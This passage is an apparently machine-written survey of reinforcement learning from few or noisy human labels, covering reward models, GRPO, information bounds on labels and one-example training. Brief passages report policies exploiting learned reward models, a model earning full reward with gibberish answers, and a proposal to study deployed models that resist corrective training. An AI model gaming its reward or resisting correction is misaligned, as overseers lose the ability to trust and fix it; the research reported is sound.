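# Reinforcement learning from very few or noisy human labels

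## How models are trained from human labels, and why labels run short

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. A training algorithm then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers call the program the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next action. They call one complete attempt at a task a rollout or an episode. A rollout might be half a minute of walking for a robot, and is usually a written answer to one prompt for a language model.

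In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most of what people want from a machine has no such score, and nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a sound legal memo. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements. Each choice between two answers, score, correction or worked example that a person supplies is a label. Training can take millions of rollouts, which are the model's attempts at a task, and people can judge only a small share of them. The methods therefore all have to use a few labels to guide training on many rollouts.

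### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a loop that later work has largely kept. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy produces rollouts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts for them.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips from those rollouts and shows them to a person, who says which clip is better.
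3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the choices collected so far.

With a reward model, people need to judge only some hundreds or thousands of pairs, because the model learns from those judgements to score every rollout that nobody looked at. Its output is a proxy reward, an automatic score used in place of a person's own judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an extra first step that developers use for language models. They first train the language model to answer questions, then collect preferences between its answers, then optimise the language model.

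When a maths problem has a known answer or a program has tests to pass, an automatic check can replace the reward model. The reward it produces is called a verifiable reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. The only human input for these tasks is the reference answers and test cases.

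### From choices to rewards

A choice between two clips is not a number, so fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how choices arise from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

```
P(A chosen over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))
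                   = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))
```

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. If the gap between the rewards is 3 instead of 1, that chance is about 95%.

Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. In the first case above, the penalty (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice moves the model more than an expected one. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the predicted probability, so comparisons determine rewards only relative to one another. Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to clips by summing the predicted reward over each clip's steps. They also assumed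 a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how large the gap in rewards is.

### From rewards to updates

Raw rewards are a poor guide to what the policy should change. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and disappointing on an easy one. Training algorithms therefore compare each rollout with a baseline and use the difference, called the advantage. An older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the extra network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the rest:

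```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If one of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets -0.58.

The update then raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. To keep the model from changing too much, the formula caps how much any one update can gain by shifting a probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. When all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no signal, even if its label was expensive. The formula works with either kind of reward. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a reward model, which suit the formula because subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary offset that comparisons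 leave undetermined.

### Kinds of label and what they cost

People can give other kinds of feedback besides comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback partly by whether the person only watches or has to produce something. Watching is easier, since a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform one, but producing something usually yields more information.

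| Label | What the person does | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Marks one output as good or bad | Quick, but hard to keep consistent with nothing alongside to judge against |
| Score | Gives one output a number, say from 1 to 5 | The same difficulty, plus holding the scale steady |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Reading both; easier than scoring, but with little information per label |
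| Ranking | Puts several outputs in order | More to keep in mind at once, in return for more information |
| Correction | Repairs an output, or takes over partway | Following the whole attempt and being able to improve on it |
| Comment | Describes in words what is right or wrong | Working out the reasons and writing them down |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Skill at the task itself, and the time to do it |
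| Reference answer | Supplies the correct result | Solving the problem, or finding a solution, once |

Comparison is among the most common kinds of label, and the time it takes depends almost entirely on what the person has to compare. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues watched clips of one or two seconds and answered in three to five seconds. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a difficult query, roughly a hundred times as long. When they also marked the good and bad passages, the average rose only to 455 seconds. Most of the time went into reading carefully enough to have an opinion, which is a reason to collect more than a choice once someone has done the reading.

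Expert labels cost even more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers produced 1,539 scores against written criteria and 1,530 pairwise judgements of legal work. This took a little over 242 hours, which the researchers valued at $48,500, or about five minutes and $16 per score or pairwise judgement. For ordinary preference data, Lambert estimates that a human label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent.

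### Few labels or few rollouts

Label efficiency is how much performance a method gains per human label, and interaction efficiency is how much it gains per rollout or environment step. A method can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by the other. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a policy learned to keep level with other cars in a driving game from roughly 1,300 comparisons, but it needed 4 million frames of play. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. That was 1.6 passes through the question set, so training scored around 26 rollouts against each reference answer without further human work, and could in principle have scored many more.

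Using fewer labels may require more computation. *AERO* (2026), which describes a method for reducing label requests, counts the two separately. A baseline that trained the policy directly on comparisons used 192,000 labels and 384,000 generated responses. AERO's method used far fewer labels but more computing power. This makes sense when labels are expensive and computing is cheap, but a claim of "efficiency" means little unless it is clear which of the two the method saves.

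Scarce reward has been treated as a research problem in its own right since 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, but is evaluated on its performance across all of them. It either requests the reward where it would be most useful (the active version) or receives it at random (the random version). The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label. The obvious baseline is to train an ordinary algorithm on only the labelled episodes, which Amodei and colleagues expected to be very slow. One test they proposed was to reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole.

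Much of the difficulty lies in finding signals that are easier to obtain than the true reward and learning when to trust them. Their example is a cleaning robot whose true reward is a person's detailed inspection. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection well, and later that visible dirt predicts it nearly as well and takes almost no effort to check. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) formalises a version of the problem in which the reward is available in some settings and missing in others, and the policy has to succeed across the wider range. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" has since become less common, but the problem remains under another name, because a reward model learns from the labelled rollouts while the policy goes on improving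 with the unlabelled ones.

In the 2017 experiments, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per simulated robotics task did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. Some policies matched or beat those trained on the real score, but the Qbert policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. An agent also learned to do a backflip, which has no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

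Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Their conclusion held for non-experts rating two-second clips, but it has not carried over to language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used as its baseline a conventional method that needed 200,000 comparisons from a simulated rater. At seven minutes per comparison, people would have needed more than 23,000 hours, or over eleven years for one person working full time.

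### Why labels stay scarce

The tasks where human judgement matters most tend to have few qualified judges, outputs that take a long time to assess, and no program that can check the result. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call such tasks "fuzzy" and study two of them, writing short stories and planning AI alignment experiments. Training directly on an expert's grades took on the order of 100,000 graded samples, with a stronger language model acting as the expert. At the pace of the *JudgmentBench* lawyers, human experts would have needed about 8,000 hours to grade that many.

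Comparisons also become outdated as the policy changes, because they describe outputs from an earlier version of it, whereas a reference answer stays correct. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the real goal. One Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Labelling therefore has to keep pace with training, which the market for labels makes difficult. Lambert reports that suppliers are short of qualified people and that buyers must book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. A contract of about $500,000, which Lambert considers small, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer would expect to discard much of the early batches.

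Many teams replace human labelers with AI judges, which removes most of the expense. The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Checking whether the AI judge is right still requires human labels.

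Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the main oversight problem is an AI system that takes too many actions for people to study each one, even though they could understand any particular action given enough time. Shlegeris considers this case more central than the commonly imagined one, in which the system's actions are too subtle for anyone ever to understand. The constraint is the human time available per action, and better oversight methods give more accuracy for the same amount of time. Shlegeris grants that the distinction between the two cases disappears for actions so subtle that a project's whole budget could not settle them. The argument is strongest for systems not much more capable than people, where a full investigation of an action would succeed but there is not enough time to investigate every action.

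Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each sample, the best strategy may be to buy many fewer labels and pay much more for each, but leaves the question to experiment. Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of labels a budget buys, from latency, the delay before they arrive. Careful labels tend to take longer, and the delay makes training on fresh outputs less effective, so higher-quality labels can have a drawback even when money is not a constraint.

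The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists both the reward model and the number of samples as open problems. According to AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, reward models make laborious human labelling go further, but they are imperfect proxies that a policy can learn to game. Errors come from the limits of the human judgements and from the reward model's generalisation from them. Both kinds of error get worse as models produce code and scientific analyses that take people too long to evaluate.

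AISI's other question is how many samples it takes to correct a deployed model that resists the training, which it proposes studying on models built to resist. If monitoring catches a deployed model doing something undesirable but not catastrophic, the developer probably will not withdraw it and may instead try to train the behaviour away. The developer cannot simply buy more labels for this, because the most direct examples of the fault are the times someone caught it.

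## What one label tells the learner, and why tens are too few

Some limits on learning from few labels apply to every training method, because they come from the labels themselves. Each label contains a limited amount of information, measured in bits (one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals), and no algorithm can extract more than that. Estimates of the reward also improve only slowly as labels accumulate. A few dozen labels therefore cannot teach a complicated reward from scratch, but they may be enough to adjust a model that can already do most of the task.

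### How much information a label holds

A yes-or-no answer holds a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p, which researchers call its pass rate. The news that one attempt succeeded or failed then carries, on average,

```
H(p) = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)   bits
```

A pass/fail label gives the learner 1 bit of information when the pass rate is 50%, and 0.47 bits when it is 10%. At 1% it gives only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and the label is easy to predict. A hundred labels at that rate provide about 8 bits in total. If the policy never succeeds, labeling its attempts provides no information.

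A label can hold more information when it has more possible answers, and most of the ceilings below are the base-2 logarithm of that number. The figure for a demonstration uses an estimate from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that the text used to train language models holds around one bit per token (a word or part of a word).

| Label | Most it can hold |
|---|---|
| Success or failure, at a 1% pass rate | 0.08 bits |
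| Comparison of two outputs | 1 bit |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Reference answer that is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 bits |
| Ranking of seven outputs | 12.3 bits |
| Demonstration of 1,000 tokens | about 1,000 bits |

The useful information in a label is usually much lower. Many of the bits in a demonstration concern the choice of words, which may have little to do with why the demonstration is good. A comparison carries less than one bit even when the person is careful, at least under the Bradley–Terry model, which treats close choices as partly random. If the learner knows that two rewards differ by 1 but not which is higher, the person picks the better output 73% of the time, and the answer carries only 0.16 bits. If the rewards differ by 3, it carries 0.72 bits.

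*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same counting to rankings. A set of K outputs has K! possible orders, so finding the right one takes at least log2(K!) comparisons. This lower bound is 48.3 for seventeen outputs and 52.5 for eighteen, so fifty error-free comparisons could order at most seventeen outputs. Even that would require choosing each pair based on the previous answers. Randomly drawn pairs waste many comparisons on orderings that earlier answers already imply.

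### Fifty comparisons, with and without errors

Fifty clean comparisons hold at most 50 bits, enough in principle to single out one hypothesis among 2^50, or about a thousand trillion. Now suppose that a quarter of the answers come back flipped at random, and the learner doesn't know which ones. Each answer then carries

```
1 - H(0.25) = 0.19 bits
```

and fifty of them carry about 9.4 bits. That is enough to single out one of roughly 700 equally likely hypotheses. It falls just short of the 9.5 bits in an ordering of six outputs.

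An error rate of 25% removes 81% of the information, so it would take about 265 noisy comparisons to match 50 clean ones. The loss is steep because labels would carry no information if half of them were flipped, and 25% is halfway to that point. Lower error rates do far less damage. The 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for would flip 5% of the labels and leave 0.71 bits in each. How often people err varies a great deal by task and has to be measured.

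A learner with too few bits can still guess, and Fano's inequality limits how well. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, use it to relate the information a decision-maker receives to the reward it forgoes. For K equally likely hypotheses, the inequality is

```
chance of a wrong choice >= 1 - (bits received + 1) / log2(K)
```

Fifty noisy comparisons give 9.4 bits, so any method that chooses among a million hypotheses picks the wrong one at least 48% of the time. A larger reward model or a longer training run does not change this bound.

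*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly points out that if a designer conveys the true reward only through a k-bit message, such as a set of choices, the proxy reward an agent builds from it can contain at most k bits of information about the true one. A reward model fitted to 50 comparisons may have billions of parameters, but the labels account for at most 50 bits of what it has learned about the labeller's preferences. The rest comes from its pretraining and its designers' assumptions. The paper argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of bits. The number depends on the agent's initial assumptions, because the designer needs no bits to rule out rewards that the agent already considers implausible.

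### Bits per episode and bits per label

Thinking Machines, an AI company, made its estimate of the information in reinforcement learning while studying how small an update a model needs. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce given text, small add-ons did worse than training the whole model once the dataset exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, an add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible, did as well as training the whole model.

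The researchers had expected this result from an argument about bits. In supervised learning every token of the text is a signal. In a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, the update from one rollout has the form

```
update = (direction that makes this rollout more likely) x (advantage)
```

The reward affects the update only through the advantage, because the direction depends only on the policy and the text it generated. The update therefore cannot contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. If the advantage takes one of B values, that is at most log2(B) bits, regardless of rollout length or model size. A simple success or failure gives about one bit per episode, so when episodes run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning.

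Thinking Machines' run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, that gives 320,000 bits. The rank-1 add-on had 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. At the same rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would supply 5.3 million bits. The company presents these figures as upper bounds and limits the claim to policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more from each episode.

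These totals count episodes, but one human label can serve many episodes. All 32 rollouts on a maths problem are graded against the same reference answer, and together they cannot reveal more about it than it contains. If every answer in the MATH run were a whole number from 0 to 999, the 10,000 labels would hold at most 100,000 bits, less than a third of the count by episodes, and fewer still if the model could already guess many of the answers. Further rollouts still help the policy learn how to reach the reference answer.

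### How fast the error falls

Bit counts describe the best case, in which every question is ideal and the learner wastes nothing. Standard practice is to fit a reward model to whatever comparisons are available. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how accurate the result can be when the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an output. For a language model, the features might be the numbers in its last layer. The learner has to estimate the d weights from n comparisons, and the error shrinks as

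```
error ~ sqrt(d / n)
```

With 20 features and 50 labels, the error is 0.63, ignoring constants. Halving the error always takes four times as many labels, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 2,000. The error is in the same units as the gaps in the Bradley–Terry formula. A 60–40 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41, so an error of 0.63 can easily reverse it.

The constants further increase the number of labels needed. One of them grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because people nearly always give the same answer on very unequal pairs, and those answers barely help to measure the gap. The number of labels also grows with the number of features, d. If d were 4,000, a plausible width for a language model's last layer, reaching an error of 0.1 would take 400,000 labels. However, Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a surface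 of much lower dimension. A good pretrained model can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by leaving fewer directions to estimate.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study easier problems, where the best action beats the others by a clear gap. The expected loss then falls exponentially, as exp(-n/H), where H measures the difficulty of the particular problem. H grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. They prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the gap. The exponential rate holds only once n is large enough, so it may not apply at fifty labels. Still, the result suggests that labels are most useful when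 the alternatives clearly differ.

Pukdee and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, obtain a related bound for more general reward models. It depends on the size of the gaps and on how well the comparisons connect the outputs to one another. If people compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays, and the two groups have nothing in common that a model could use, no number of answers will place both groups on one scale.

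### Why the policy needs labels in the right places

The square-root formula measures error on pairs like the ones people compared. Training then pushes the policy toward outputs with high predicted rewards, which may be unlike those in the compared pairs. Coverage is how well the comparisons determine the rewards of the outputs a good policy would produce. Zhu and colleagues show that the policy's loss is at most the estimation error multiplied by a coverage term, and construct a small example in which the usual method fails for lack of coverage.

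The example has four actions and two features that matter. The true reward is -1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | -0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | -1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, and the last is between B and C. Although C is better than B by one point, the person has a 27% chance of picking B under the Bradley–Terry model. When that happens, the fitted model assigns a positive weight to the first feature and ranks A and B highest. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, then chooses A or B and loses at least one point compared with D. More comparisons of A with B cannot correct this, because both actions have the same value for the first feature. The greedy policy's expected loss therefore stays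 above 0.1 however large n becomes.

A pessimistic learner keeps every set of weights that fits the answers reasonably well and judges each action by its lowest reward under any of them. A and B score low because both depend on a weight that only one comparison has measured. D depends only on the second weight, which the many comparisons of A with B have measured precisely, so the learner eventually picks D even though nobody compared D with anything. Until it has enough labels to pick D, it can choose C and lose only 0.1.

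Nobody can compute this exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, and interpret the common penalty for drifting from a reference model as one of them, because it keeps the policy near outputs that the labels cover. Without this kind of restraint, a policy can exploit errors in its reward model, which leads to over-optimisation. But fifty comparisons leave most directions uncertain, so a properly cautious learner stays close to where it began and improves only a little.

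Collecting new labels as the policy improves can help, because the new comparisons concern outputs closer to the target policy's. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, quantify this for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let C be the coverage coefficient, which increases as the base model becomes less likely to produce what the target policy would. To reach an error of ε, a learner that receives labels only on the base model's outputs needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. One that receives labels on a new batch of outputs after each update needs about C × ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, C is multiplied by 100 in the first case and by about 2.3 in the second.

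That saving requires every batch to be larger than about C, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the distance between the base model and the target. A team with fifty labels may not have enough to complete the first batch. The proof also assumes that every answer follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Kim and colleagues still found the predicted advantage in experiments on practical alignment tasks, where labelling fresh outputs beat training on a fixed set.

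### Questions per rollout

If labels have to follow the policy, a natural worry is that longer training will need ever more of them. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that it need not. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person:

1. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that agree with the answers so far.
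2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a rollout, the interface checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree about it. If they do, it returns that reward and asks the person nothing.
3. If they disagree, the person compares the rollout with one fixed reference rollout, several times over. The interface estimates the reward from the share of wins and discards the functions that no longer fit.

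The algorithm needs no more rollouts than it would with a true reward. The number of questions depends on the reward's complexity and the accuracy the algorithm needs, so it does not grow in proportion to the number of rollouts.

For a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the proven bounds are on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/ε² questions, where ε is the tolerance. The bound on questions also has a factor that depends on how random the answers are. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a tolerance of 1 out of a maximum reward of 10, the bounds come to 40,000 episodes and at least 160,000 questions, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues improve on the approach with a more specialised algorithm, but the bounds give no reason to think that tens of labels would be enough. The proof also treats repeated answers to the same question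 as independent, whereas a person who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat the first answer.

Wang and colleagues also show that perfectly consistent answers can be a disadvantage. If the person always picks the better rollout, however small the difference, the labels give the order of the rollouts but not the size of the gaps between them. The learner then cannot determine whether a chance at an excellent outcome is worth the risk of a poor one, and the best policy may be impossible to identify. Under Bradley–Terry, how often the person picks the worse rollout indicates how close the two are in quality. This works only if the learner has the correct rule relating gaps to choices. Uncertainty between just two candidate rules can leave the best policy undetermined.

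### Noise in the updates

Policy-gradient updates have variance even when the reward is perfect. The labels limit what a policy can learn about the reward, and this variance determines how many rollouts the policy needs to learn it.

Suppose GRPO samples 16 rollouts for a problem with a 1% pass rate. About 85% of the time, all 16 fail and the group contributes nothing. When exactly one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets -0.26. That one rollout then dominates the update, and training reinforces everything it contains, including steps that didn't contribute to its success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) formalises the problem that, when successes are rare, GRPO estimates what success looks like from very few samples, often from one.

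Larger groups of rollouts help by raising the signal-to-noise ratio. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives this ratio for GRPO and shows that, when noise dominates, it rises roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts in a group and also depends on the pass rate. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that larger groups multiply the computation needed for generation, and that the group's average remains a noisy baseline.

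Extra rollouts need no further labels, but they only reduce the noise around the training reward. If that reward comes from a model fitted to fifty comparisons, more rollouts make the policy better at maximizing the model's estimate, including its errors.

### When a few bits are enough

The argument from bits, that reinforcement learning is short of information, seems hard to reconcile with how well it works on language models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. The entire change takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

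One explanation for why a success label can teach so much with so few bits is that they all concern whether the model solved the problem. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them help to predict the next word and have little bearing on whether the model solves a problem. In practice, training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts tends to do worse than policy gradients, even though imitation gets a signal from every token. This suggests that the number of bits isn't all that matters, though the comparison is imperfect because policy gradients also learn from failures.

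How much one bit improves the result also varies from problem to problem. The number of bits limits how many possibilities the labels can distinguish, but not how much better the chosen one is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers a researcher who trains eight models and uses labels only to choose the best. The choice conveys at most three bits, but a single bit can separate a perfect model from a poor one. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) describes a decision problem at the other extreme, in which each unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits.

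A strong base model makes the first situation more likely, because it may already produce the behaviour people want some of the time. *It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* reports that reinforcement learning on maths reasoning changes the model's choice at only 1–3% of token positions, and that the newly favoured token was always among the base model's top five. Correcting the model at those positions alone recovered a large part of the improvement, while corrections at random positions did not. Changes this small help explain how training on a single example can work. However, maths results may make this argument look stronger than it is. The 13-parameter experiment used a Qwen model, and Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its main comparison because their pretraining included data that improves maths performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning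 added.

The explanation also assumes that the reward is correct. This is reasonable when a program checks a maths answer, but much less so when humans make comparisons and a quarter of their labels are flipped. Each label is then mostly noise and carries at most 0.19 bits about the task.

Tens of labels are too few for a model that starts far from the goal. A policy that chooses among four actions in each of 100 states takes 200 bits to write down. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that an optimal policy of this size carries exactly that much information about its environment, if every possible environment was equally likely beforehand. The learner has to acquire this information, though some of it can come from unlabelled rollouts, which show where actions lead. Language models once had a similar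 problem. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, several sources suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

The argument still limits how far a few labels can move a model. If the wanted behaviour is one of about 700 that the base model makes equally plausible, fifty comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped could in principle be enough to find it. With a million equally plausible behaviours, any method using the same fifty labels will pick the wrong one about half the time or more.

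## Training on one or a few examples when the model already has the skill

Training on a single labelled problem can raise a language model's maths score about as much as training on a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model heavily pretrained on mathematics, on one geometry problem with a reference answer. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems including that one. Its average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

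Most of the later evidence suggests that training on one or a few examples brings out a skill the model already has. When the model lacks the skill, training on one example barely improves its performance, even on tasks it can learn from a full training set.

### One problem, two million rollouts

The algorithm is ordinary GRPO, and only the dataset is unusual:

1. The software copies the problem 128 times to fill a training batch.
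2. The model writes a group of eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 rollouts per step.
3. A program gives a reward of 1 to each rollout whose final answer matches the reference answer and 0 to the rest, and GRPO updates the model.
4. This repeats for up to 2,000 steps, and the software saves a copy of the model every 20 steps.

The training formula also includes an entropy bonus, a term that favours varied outputs.

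Training on a second problem alone, about wind on a sail, worked nearly as well (72.8%). In this problem, the pressure on a sail is proportional to its area times the cube of the wind speed. An 8 mph wind puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet of sail, and the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

```
4  = k × 2 × 8³            so k = 1/256
32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³      so V³ = 2048 and V ≈ 12.7
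```

The untrained model usually gets every step right until the cube root. Out of 128 attempts, 58% gave 12.7 and about 6% gave 12.8, the dataset's slightly inaccurate reference answer. If only 12.8 earns the reward, about 40% of the groups of eight contain at least one rewarded answer in the first step, so about 50 of the 128 groups provide a training signal. Changing the reference answer to 12.7 made little difference to the result.

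Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. With the geometry problem, the six-benchmark average rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. A group in which every rollout is correct gives GRPO no learning signal, but the entropy bonus keeps causing occasional mistakes. When one rollout in eight is wrong, its advantage is -2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, so training strongly discourages whatever led to the mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model tries different ways of reasoning and that training on the one problem eliminates those that fail. They leave a rigorous explanation to later work, but without the entropy bonus they saw little improvement after about step 150.

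Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found much less of this effect. They trained the same model on eight problems, and it gained at most 1.5 more points on MATH500 after its training reward levelled off. Their training formula has no entropy bonus, which may explain the difference.

The model overfit only after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million rollouts. Its answers to that problem then turned into gibberish in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in. They still earned the full reward because the program checks only the final answer. On test problems, the model kept writing readable solutions, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860.

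### Why one reference answer goes so far

A person's judgement applies only to the outputs they judged, so each new batch needs either new judgements or a reward model to predict them. A reference answer can be reused, because a program can compare any number of new rollouts with it using very little compute per rollout. The geometry run used one label for 2,048,000 rollouts, which would have taken a person about 2,300 hours to judge at four seconds each.

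The label for the sail problem provided only about 4 bits of information, because the model already answered 12.8 about one time in sixteen. The model already had the methods for solving competition problems, and checking its answers against the label made it use the successful ones more often.

This advantage applies to tasks where a program can recognise a correct result, as in much of mathematics and coding. One comparison between two short stories does not provide an automatic check of this kind.

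### What the single label leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training with one label takes as much computing as training on the full set, and may take more.

The run also relied on many other labels. To find promising examples, Wang and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 labelled problems, then ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during training, measured as variance. The sail problem ranked first and the geometry problem thirteenth. The researchers then chose which saved copy of the model to report by its average score on the six test benchmarks, which together contain about 1,500 problems with reference answers. A team with only one label could not rank problems or choose a saved copy in this way.

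The ranking turned out to be mostly unnecessary. Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of the problems raised its MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. Training on the problem ranked last of 1,209 raised the score to 72.2%. The other two problems did much worse. One had a wrong reference answer and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B. Two runs on randomly drawn examples reached 58.7% and 63.0% on MATH500, compared with 65.2% for an example chosen by the ranking method.

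A team can therefore probably pick an example at random, provided that the model sometimes solves it. The team still needs a way to decide when to stop training, and here that decision was based on the benchmark labels.

### How much of the gain is formatting

The starting score of 36.0% understates what the model could do. Only about 60% of its MATH500 responses put a final answer in the box that the grading program looks for, and as many as 40% ended by repeating the same text over and over. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly.

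Wang and colleagues measured this by rewarding any response with a readable final answer, correct or not. With that reward, training on the sail problem raised the model's MATH500 score to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the answer had to be correct. Formatting could therefore account for about 80% of the gain on that test and two-thirds of the average gain over the six benchmarks.

Other comparisons also make the result less surprising:

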